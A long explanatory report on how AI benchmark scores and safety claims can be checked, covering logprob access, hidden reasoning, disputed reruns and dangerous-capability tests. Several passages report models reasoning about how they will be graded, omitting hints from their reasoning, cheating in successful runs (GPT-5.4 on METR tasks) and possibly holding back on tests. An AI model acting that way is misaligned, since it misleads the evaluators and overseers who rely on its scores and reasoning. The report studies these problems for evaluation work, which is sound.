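The same example shows why Miller warns about lowering the temperature. At temperature zero, a model always gives the answer it favors, so on a true-or-false question a 51% chance of being right becomes 100% and a 49% chance becomes 0%. With every item at 0% or 100%, the variance is 1/4 again. In a second example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread between one-third and 1, setting the temperature to zero also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

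### Why this works poorly for long reasoning

Most leading models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning that came before it. The overall chance of a right answer is an average over every chain of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{right} \mid r).$$

The logprob of the final letter gives only the last term, for the one chain the model wrote. By that point the chain has usually reached an answer, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. Suppose 70% of a model's chains reach the right conclusion, after which the model gives the right letter a probability of 99%. The other 30% reach a wrong conclusion, and the right letter gets 1%. The model seems almost certain in every run, although it is wrong in about three out of ten. Using the final probability as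 the score would cut the variance between attempts by less than 5%.

Adding up the logprobs of the whole chain doesn't help either, because that gives the probability of one exact text. For a chain of 5,000 tokens with an average probability of 0.9 each, that is about 1 in 10²²⁹, even if the model reaches the right answer every time in slightly different words.

Miller therefore recommends repeated attempts for such tests. The cost depends on what a researcher wants to know. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so an attempt with 5,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 20 cents. Five attempts at each of 198 items would cost about $200, which most research groups can afford. Estimating the model's success rate on one item with a standard error of 1 percentage point could take 2,500 attempts and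 cost $500.

### Finding out how a company runs its model

Outsiders have also used logprobs to learn undisclosed facts about models. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the numerical precision in which several commercial models produced their logits, the raw scores for the next token. Companies often use lower precision because it takes less memory and computation. A low-precision format can represent only certain numbers, so there are gaps between the values a logit can take.

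Converting logits to logprobs hides those gaps because it subtracts the same unknown constant from every logit. Zhang and colleagues searched for a constant that, when added to every logprob, would give only values that a particular number format allows. Twenty logprobs from one request were enough for this search. The researchers found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format called BF16.

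The finding covers only the last step of the calculation, and the rest of a model may run at a different precision. It also doesn't show that the newer models are worse. But a benchmark score doesn't reveal precision, and a company could test a model in one format and sell it in another. With logprobs, outsiders could repeat the measurement every month and notice if the format changed.

### What developers expose in late 2026

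OpenAI has withdrawn logprobs from its strongest models. The September entry for GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists logprobs and custom temperatures as unsupported. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers must leave logprobs out of any request in which a GPT-6 model reasons. They can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that those three models still return logprobs when reasoning is off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2.

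Turning reasoning off to get logprobs makes the model weaker, so the results may not apply to a headline score from a run with reasoning on. Logprob support can also vary between models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tried GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 got some logprobs, but requests for several alternatives per token worked only on some models. These are users' own tests, and OpenAI may have changed the service since.

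Anthropic's documentation covers logprobs only indirectly, in *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which explains how to send requests to Claude using software written for OpenAI's models. It lists the logprobs setting as "Ignored" and the matching response field as always empty. That applies only to requests sent this way, but an opinion article that O'Reilly republished reports that Anthropic has never provided logprobs at all. Claude Fable 5.2 also rejects prefilling, in which a user writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there, so outsiders can't use prefilling to test how it would continue a given text.

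Google added logprobs to Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* presented them as a way to see the model's chosen token and the leading alternatives. Two forum threads suggest that Google has since withdrawn logprobs from the 3.x models, but they don't settle the matter, and neither deals with later models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, on Google's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that two preview models don't support logprobs, though requests had worked until that day. In J_Kvt's later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply states that the 3.x models no longer return them and that this is intentional, but the thread doesn't identify the replier's role. The O'Reilly article, however, reports that Google still provides the top 20.

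Ordinary customers of OpenAI and Anthropic cannot see raw reasoning text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to GPT-5.5 and related models, explains that customers can see how many reasoning tokens a model used but not the tokens themselves. They can request a summary, though OpenAI may first require their organisation to verify its identity. The O'Reilly article reports that Google also provides only summaries.

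Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Recent Claude models return none of it by default, and if customers ask for a summary, a different model writes it. Several of these models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Each response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which customers can send back to continue a conversation but can't read.

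Anthropic used to share more of its models' reasoning. According to an October 2025 version of its documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and customers who needed full reasoning from Claude 4 models could contact Anthropic's sales team.

### What researchers can't study from a summary

A summary of a model's reasoning may be enough to see which approach the model took to a problem, but it is much less useful for finding where the model went wrong. According to the O'Reilly article, a full record can show whether the model misunderstood the question, made a faulty step, or sampled an unlucky final token. A summary may leave out the faulty step or reword it so that the argument looks sound.

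Counting how often something occurs in the reasoning is even less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on "verbalized metagaming", a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI can search the raw text for this, but outsiders have only summaries. Suppose the model does it in 5% of runs and the summaries keep 40% of those mentions. Outsiders would then count 2%. If OpenAI improved its summariser to keep 80%, the count would double even though the model hadn't changed. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised the name and substance of that section, and outsiders could not apply the new definition to the raw text.

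Summaries also rule out tests of whether the written reasoning reflects what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Outsiders could repeat that experiment because both models showed their full reasoning. With only a summary, they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to mention the hint or the summariser had dropped it. The low percentages also show that even the complete reasoning text can omit things that affected the answer.

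Other experiments require researchers to change the reasoning, for example by deleting a step or inserting an error, and then have the model continue from there to see whether its conclusion changes. According to the O'Reilly article, no major provider lets customers write or edit the reasoning of its closed models. Researchers can run these experiments on open-weight models, but the results may not carry over to the closed models whose scores they want to understand.

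### Why developers withhold them

The main commercial reason to withhold logprobs and raw reasoning is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Logprobs show a competitor how the model weighed the alternatives to each token it picked, so each training example is more informative than the answer alone. Raw reasoning also helps with distillation because it shows how the model reached the answer. Anthropic describes its reasoning summaries as "preventing misuse" but does not specify the misuse on that page.

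OpenAI gave a fuller explanation for hiding its model's reasoning in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced its first reasoning model. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it believed this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable. It didn't want to show users the resulting unfiltered text. This is a reason to keep raw reasoning out of a consumer product, but a researcher studying manipulation would want to see that text.

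Releasing logprobs could also reveal trade secrets. Zhang and colleagues learned only a minor technical detail, but other researchers have shown that logprobs can expose more of a commercial model's internal structure.

The O'Reilly article replies that companies already run several interfaces for different customers and could add an advanced one with full reasoning and at least the top 20 logprobs. It proposes offering this to software developers in general, which would leave the distillation problem unsolved. The case for giving vetted researchers access is stronger. Anthropic already restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass a verification programme, and OpenAI has a trusted-access programme for its biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind. Either company could use a similar process to decide who sees logprobs or raw reasoning.

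Limits on volume would make distillation through such an interface difficult. A 1,000-item multiple-choice test requires probabilities at only 1,000 positions, far fewer than a competitor would want for training a model. But these limits wouldn't protect every trade secret, since Zhang and colleagues needed only one request. To guard against their method, a developer could round the probabilities to the nearest percentage point, which would remove the fine detail the method relies on but leave enough for a study of calibration. Rounded probabilities would be too coarse for studying rare behaviour, where the probabilities of interest are far below 1%.

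## Published scores that outsiders tried to reproduce

Outsiders who can use both a model and a test can check a published score by running the test again. On simple tests, the new score usually agrees with the published one. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for one leading model from each of eight developers. The largest difference was 2.8 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

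This check could not have detected a small exaggeration. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, so only a difference of about 4 to 6 points would have been distinguishable from chance. Developers reported seven of the eight published scores, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's. On average, the seven exceeded Epoch AI's scores by 1.1 points, which could easily be luck.

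In four well-known cases, the gap was about 15 points or more.

### LLaMA 65B on MMLU

Meta reported in early 2023 that its LLaMA 65B model answered just over 63% of MMLU questions correctly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, then tested the model for its Open LLM Leaderboard and got 48.8%. In a forum thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user pointed out that Meta had used custom prompts without disclosing them. Another user had run MMLU through HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite, and come close to Meta's figure.

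The harness caused the 15-point gap. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* ran the same models through three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, which Meta had adapted; HELM; and the harness that the leaderboard used, from the non-profit EleutherAI.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
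| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed slightly. For example, EleutherAI's version left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The programs also used different methods to identify the model's answer. Suppose the right answer is B, and the model's most likely next tokens are "The" at 30%, B at 25% and A at 20%. The original code compared only the four letters, so it would select B and give a 1. HELM used the token the model would actually write, "The", and would give a 0. EleutherAI's harness used the combined probability of the letter and the full text of the option. If the text of option B has a probability of 40% after the letter B, and the text of option A has 60% after the letter A, the combined probabilities are 10% for B and 12% for A, so the harness would select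 A and give a 0.

EleutherAI's harness lowered LLaMA 65B's score by 15 points, raised GPT-NeoX 20B's by 7, and ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B. Adding a fixed number of points to every score could not have corrected these differences.

Hugging Face could settle the question because it had the model's weights and the code of all three programs. EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their MMLU test to match the original. Outsiders could not repeat the whole investigation on a closed model that doesn't return logprobs, because two of the three methods need logprobs.

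Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models with the same five worked examples per subject and published all the prompts and responses. It used standard prompts for every model except Claude. Disputes over these scores are easier to resolve because anyone who gets a different score can look for the first prompt or response that differs.

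### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. In December 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a livestream that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems. Chen said that o3 had solved over 25% internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to an article on BusinessGhana. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on 18 April.

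A 15-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. If OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors.

One possible reason the scores differed is that OpenAI had changed o3 before releasing it. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for cost and everyday usefulness, Candid.Technology reported. ARC Prize also found that the public model differed from the early version it had tested on its own benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three more possible reasons: a more powerful scaffold at OpenAI, more test-time compute, and a different selection of problems. Epoch AI's own token limit may also have contributed, because in November 2025 it raised the limit tenfold after seeing more models run out.

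OpenAI's December results also included a lower o3 score that matched Epoch AI's 10%, which suggests that extra computing accounted for much of the gap. One way to use extra computing is to have a model try each problem many times and submit its most common answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 5%. A single attempt scores 0.3 on average, but the most common answer in 100 attempts will almost always be right. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to show whether it used this method.

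The Decoder gives the score as 25.2%, which no single run on 180 problems can produce, since 45 correct answers make 25.0% and 46 make 25.6%. Unless the figure contains an error, OpenAI must have averaged at least three runs or used a different number of problems. A similar dispute arose over o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, which scored 32% in OpenAI's evaluation and 11% in Epoch AI's. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's comment on that gap: "We lack full insight into their methods."

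OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath gave people another reason to want an outside check. Many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about the funding, and Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. The differences in model and settings could produce the gap between 25% and 10%, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. A better test would compare a model's score on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacks with its score on the rest.

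Both o3 scores also come from a faulty test. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version while the rankings stayed similar. The old o3 scores were therefore probably too low, but the faults don't explain why one was so much higher than the other. To find out why, an outsider would need the December model, its scaffold and its computing budget, or at least the transcripts.

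### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing exam for lawyers in most US states. OpenAI put that score at about the 90th percentile of test takers.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez reran the multiple-choice part of the exam and got a score that matched the published one. He disputed the published percentile, which depends on which test-takers GPT-4 is compared with.

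| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th | |
| July test takers in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

OpenAI's figure fits the February results. Many people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and as a group they score lower. A client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer would care most about the last row, since everyone in that group had passed. The figures for first-time takers and for people who passed are less certain than the July figure, because Martínez relied on statistical assumptions to estimate them.

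Published exam statistics were enough to settle most of the questions about GPT-4's bar exam result, so an outsider could have done the calculation without using the model. The essay score is harder to check. Martínez questioned how the graders had marked the essays, and a firm answer would require trained bar examiners to mark the same essays under the official guidelines.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

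ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. ARC Prize verified the result but also gave the same model a score of 70.3%, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

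It was clear from the start that the 30-point gap came from a difference in setup. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Readers who saw only the 100% would have thought Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79% according to another post by Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. But Fable 5.2 was tested on the standard setup, where Astra scored lower.

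Both of Astra's scores are useful. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading products to find out how much a model can do. It also warns that developers who customise the software for each model may end up tuning it to the test. To judge the 100%, a reader would want to know what the adapted setup added and whether its designers developed it on the environments used for scoring. To rank the two models at their best, the reader would also need a score for Fable 5.2 on a setup adapted for Claude.

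### Reruns that look the same on average

In all four cases, somebody noticed that two numbers differed, but a rerun can also go wrong without changing the average much. To look for such faults, Batzner and colleagues ran three older open-weight models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's official records item by item. They matched the items by giving each one a fingerprint calculated from its prompt and correct answer.

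The items could be matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three used Entity-Matching, which tests whether two product listings describe the same thing. The original run and the rerun each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but none of the items were the same. HELM draws items from a table at random, using a fixed starting number so that everyone gets the same selection. A newer version of a common data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same draw picked different products. The two average scores could still have been close, which would have led a reader to take the rerun for a success.

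On a test of reasoning in ordinary language, Pythia scored zero in the official records but slightly above zero in the rerun. The official responses were empty because Pythia had begun each answer with a line break, and HELM was set to cut off the response at the first line break. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that a weak model had done badly twice. The official run used Pythia through an outside company's service, while Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves.

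On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two sets of scores agreed on about 92% of items for each of the three models. The test uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has a chance $p$ of getting an item right, two runs give the same mark with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If the chance of success $p$ is about 4% on every item, the two runs should agree on 92% of items on average. Both would score about 4%, but they would rarely succeed on the same items. If some items are easier than others, the runs agree more often for the same average score. The calculation is only approximate because the official records contained one answer per item and the rerun produced five.

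Apart from these faults, the reruns mostly matched the official records, as IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* also notes. Some answers still differed, mainly Pythia's. Batzner and colleagues could not tell whether numerical precision, the software that ran the model or something else caused the differences, because the official records lacked those details. They could find the other faults only because Stanford had published the prompts and responses.

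### How often the settings are missing

Most published scores come with too little information for a proper rerun. Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 results for 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and 96.5% of those combinations lacked at least one basic setting. Every combination that involved an agent test lacked a description of the evaluation plan and its limits. The collection included 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, and 202 of these (95%) lacked the temperature, the token limit or both. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

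Omitting the temperature is a minor problem for GPT-5, because OpenAI does not let customers change it. Omitting the token limit matters more, since a reasoning model that runs out of tokens before it answers a question gets a 0 for that question. The collection may also make reporting look worse than it is, because contributors may have copied a score but overlooked a setting listed in an appendix.

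Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Some of the 94 differences are probably due to chance, because Reuel and colleagues used the same threshold for small tests as for large ones. Others may come from different models sharing a name. For example, they found scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models.

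Programs can calculate a measure differently but report it under the same name. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 or 8.79 on the same text, depending on which program calculates it. Both programs add up the same prediction error, $L$, but one calculates $e^{L/N_{\text{tokens}}}$ and the other $e^{L/N_{\text{words}}}$. The text has about 1.28 tokens per word, so the second number is larger. A reader who saw the two figures in different papers might conclude that one version of the model was much worse.

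Developers often reuse published scores for competing models without rerunning those models. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) sampled 40 technical reports on open-weight models at random. In 22 of them, the developer had taken some or all of the scores for competing models from other reports. The developer had rerun the competing models under one setup in only 8, as Mistral did for Mistral 7B. Türkoğlu used language models to classify the reports and a script to check their quotations, but no human checked the classifications. The sample also left out models whose documentation linked to no paper, and those are probably worse documented.

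A developer sometimes has to copy a score, for instance when it has no access to the competing model. But if the report doesn't mark which scores are copied, readers can't tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or from the tests.

### Why access to the model may not be enough

An outsider who knows every setting may still be unable to repeat a run because the model has changed. Companies update the models behind their interfaces, so the same request can produce different scores at different times, as Latent Space notes in an introduction to an interview with the leaderboard's lead maintainer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether certain numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time, and the June version 51%.

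Dated model versions partly solve this problem, since a customer can keep requesting the same one until the company retires it. After that, researchers can only study saved responses. Even while an older and a newer version are both available, researchers can learn little about which items the older one got right by rerunning the test on the newer one, because an upgrade can make some answers worse while the average score rises.

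Open-weight models don't disappear in this way, but many researchers can't afford to run the largest ones themselves, so they pay a hosting company to do it. Epoch AI tested several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same, and every model's score varied between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished responses, and others cut off responses earlier than advertised. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting was lost when requests went through an intermediary, so gpt-oss 120B performed the same at all three levels.

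Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in that experiment, which made the hosts look worse than they would in its normal tests. Normally it retries until the errors stop, but sometimes they don't. When it first ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, requests for 21 of the 290 problems still failed after at least ten tries, and Epoch AI marked those problems wrong. Gemini scored 10%. If it had done as well on those 21 problems as on the others, it would have scored nearly 11%.

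The choice of interface can affect scores much more. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, the customer service test, through the company's own interface than through the standard format that most companies support. An outsider who used the standard format would have got a much lower score, even with the same model and questions.

For agents, the scaffold causes the largest differences. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Outsiders can build their own scaffold when the developer's is private, but if they get a lower score, they can't tell whether the developer's score was wrong or their scaffold was worse. Computing budgets cause the same problem, since a university is unlikely to match what a large company spends on a headline result.

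The prompt now matters less on simple tests. Epoch AI found that four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond had different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When it tried different combinations of these settings on gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

### Testing whether an interface still serves the same model

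Researchers can test for a change in the model directly, without relying on a benchmark score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed collecting several responses to each of a set of prompts from a company's interface and comparing them with responses from a copy of the model that the researcher trusts. Their test measures how similar the responses are within each group and between the two groups:

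$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are responses from the interface, $y$ and $y'$ are responses from the trusted copy, and $k$ measures the similarity of two responses. If both groups come from the same model, responses are as similar between the groups as within them, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose the only possible responses are A and B, and $k$ is 1 if two responses match and 0 if they don't. The interface gives A 60% of the time and the trusted copy gives A 80% of the time. Two responses from the interface then match 52% of the time, two from the trusted copy match 68% of the time, and one of each matches 56% of the time. The result is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. To see whether chance could produce a value that large, the researcher shuffles all the responses into two new groups many times and recalculates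 the value after each shuffle.

The test typically detected the changes that Gao and colleagues tried, such as lower numerical precision, about 77% of the time, using an average of ten responses per prompt. They then applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave responses that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. The test does not identify the cause of a difference, and a difference does not necessarily mean that the model is worse.

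More specialised methods can also detect reduced precision, but Epoch AI notes that they require a correctly configured local copy of the model, knowledge of the host's software and control over settings such as the random seed, which some hosts don't offer. The method that needs only 20 logprobs doesn't require a local copy, but it doesn't work on the many closed models that no longer return logprobs.

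Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. They can save its responses on the day of release and compare them with later ones, which would reveal a change since that day. But to tell whether the released model was the one the developer had tested beforehand, they would need the developer's responses from the original evaluation, along with the prompts and settings that produced them.

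## Safety claims that rest on unpublished results

Developers test whether a model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by breaking into a company's network. A low score is evidence that the model can't do these things, and a developer may rely on that score when deciding to release the model. Outsiders usually can't repeat these tests because they often use secret questions and versions of the model without the safeguards in the public release.

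### From a low score to a missing ability

Suppose a developer gives an agent 30 attempts to break into a simulated company network. Every attempt fails, and the developer concludes that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. That conclusion depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| The test covers the danger | Sample tasks, and an explanation of how they relate to the real harm |
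| Elicitation was adequate | The tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget, and the results with more of each |
| Grading was sound | The transcripts and the grader's decisions |
| The model did not hold back | Its reasoning, and its behaviour when it has no reason to suspect a test |
| The threshold was justified | The score that would have counted as dangerous, and the reason for choosing it |

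The score provides none of this evidence. A high score needs less support, because a model that breaks into the network without cheating has the ability even if the elicitation was poor. This makes it easier to show that a model can do something dangerous than to show that it can't.

The computing budget alone can change a test result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that testers present such a result as a lower bound.

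Bad grading can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours. After human reviewers found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### Zero successes in 30 attempts

Even if all five assumptions hold, the model may have failed 30 times by bad luck. If its true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest success rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

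$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 9.5% of the time. At a 9.5% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer would need 299 attempts without a success, and to lower it to 0.1%, almost 3,000.

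The upper limit on the model's success rate is higher if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the developer ran ten attempts at each of three randomly chosen tasks, and the model either always succeeds at a given task or always fails. The nine extra attempts at each task then add no information, and three failed tasks are compatible with a model that can do up to 63% of such tasks. A reader who sees only "0 out of 30" can't tell which calculation to use.

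### What the failed attempts looked like

Transcripts would show how many of the 30 attempts tested the model's ability. If the model refused in six and a tool crashed in four, only 20 attempts remain, and the upper limit on its success rate rises from 9.5% to 13.9%. The refusals are weak evidence of safety if an attacker could get around them by rewording the request.

A score of zero also doesn't distinguish near misses from early failures. Suppose that in 12 of the remaining 20 attempts the agent completed every stage of the attack except the last. Another agent that failed at the first stage every time would also score zero. The first agent is much closer to being dangerous, because a better tool or a person who helps with one step might be enough for it to succeed. Twelve failures at the last stage are compatible with a success rate at that stage of up to 22%.

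In some tests of dangerous ability, OpenAI counts refusals as successes to give a deliberately high estimate. *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on that model's system card, argues that the few large increases in its scores are probably artefacts of this method. For example, a model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 30 gets an adjusted score of 70%. If the next model answers 35 correctly and refuses 45, its adjusted score rises to 80% despite fewer correct answers. Publishing the number of refusals would let readers see how much of a change in score came from refusals and how much from correct answers.

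### What reports left out in 2025

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a checklist meant to make reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models easier to judge. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to the threat, test construction and grading, elicitation, results, comparison scores (such as those of human experts) and interpretation.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria instead of 28 because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those 16 were met fully by one or more.

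Individual reports scored much lower than that combined total. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They didn't include an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of what result would have disproved the developer's conclusion. Readers therefore had little basis for judging whether the tests covered the danger, the elicitation was adequate, or the threshold made sense. These were some of the most detailed reports of their time, and the developers wrote them before STREAM existed.

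The o3 report shows how much the format of a question can affect scores. On a virology troubleshooting test, OpenAI gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct option, but SecureBio, which created the test, recommends the harder task of picking every correct option. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, on a slightly different set of questions, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

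The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the others. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example, with dangerous details removed if necessary, because a single question would reveal little of the test.

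In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the same three companies for not explaining why their results showed that the models were safe. In the results OpenAI published from four biology tests, o3 did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the rest. OpenAI still judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, without explaining how it reached that judgement. It also said that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. Its Deep Research product had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

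Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation had made models look less capable than they were. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable, but the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, that model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not ruled out the possibility that it was.

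The number of attempts allowed makes a similar difference to the score. When Google DeepMind recalculated the result of its only test of AI research ability to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. A model with that success rate would usually fail if given only one attempt.

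Stein-Perlman called the elicitation examples cherry-picked, because the companies had published too little for a systematic comparison. One reader replied that high thresholds are reasonable because the tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, which a model would need to be useful in practice. If so, a high score is weak evidence of danger, but the developer should still explain what would count as strong evidence. The reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning better. Stein-Perlman also doubted that the results had much effect on what companies did.

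### What system cards claim in 2026

Developers now acknowledge that their models have some dangerous abilities they used to rule out. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The case for releasing such a model has to rest on its safeguards and behavior, so claims about these are now the ones outsiders most need to check.

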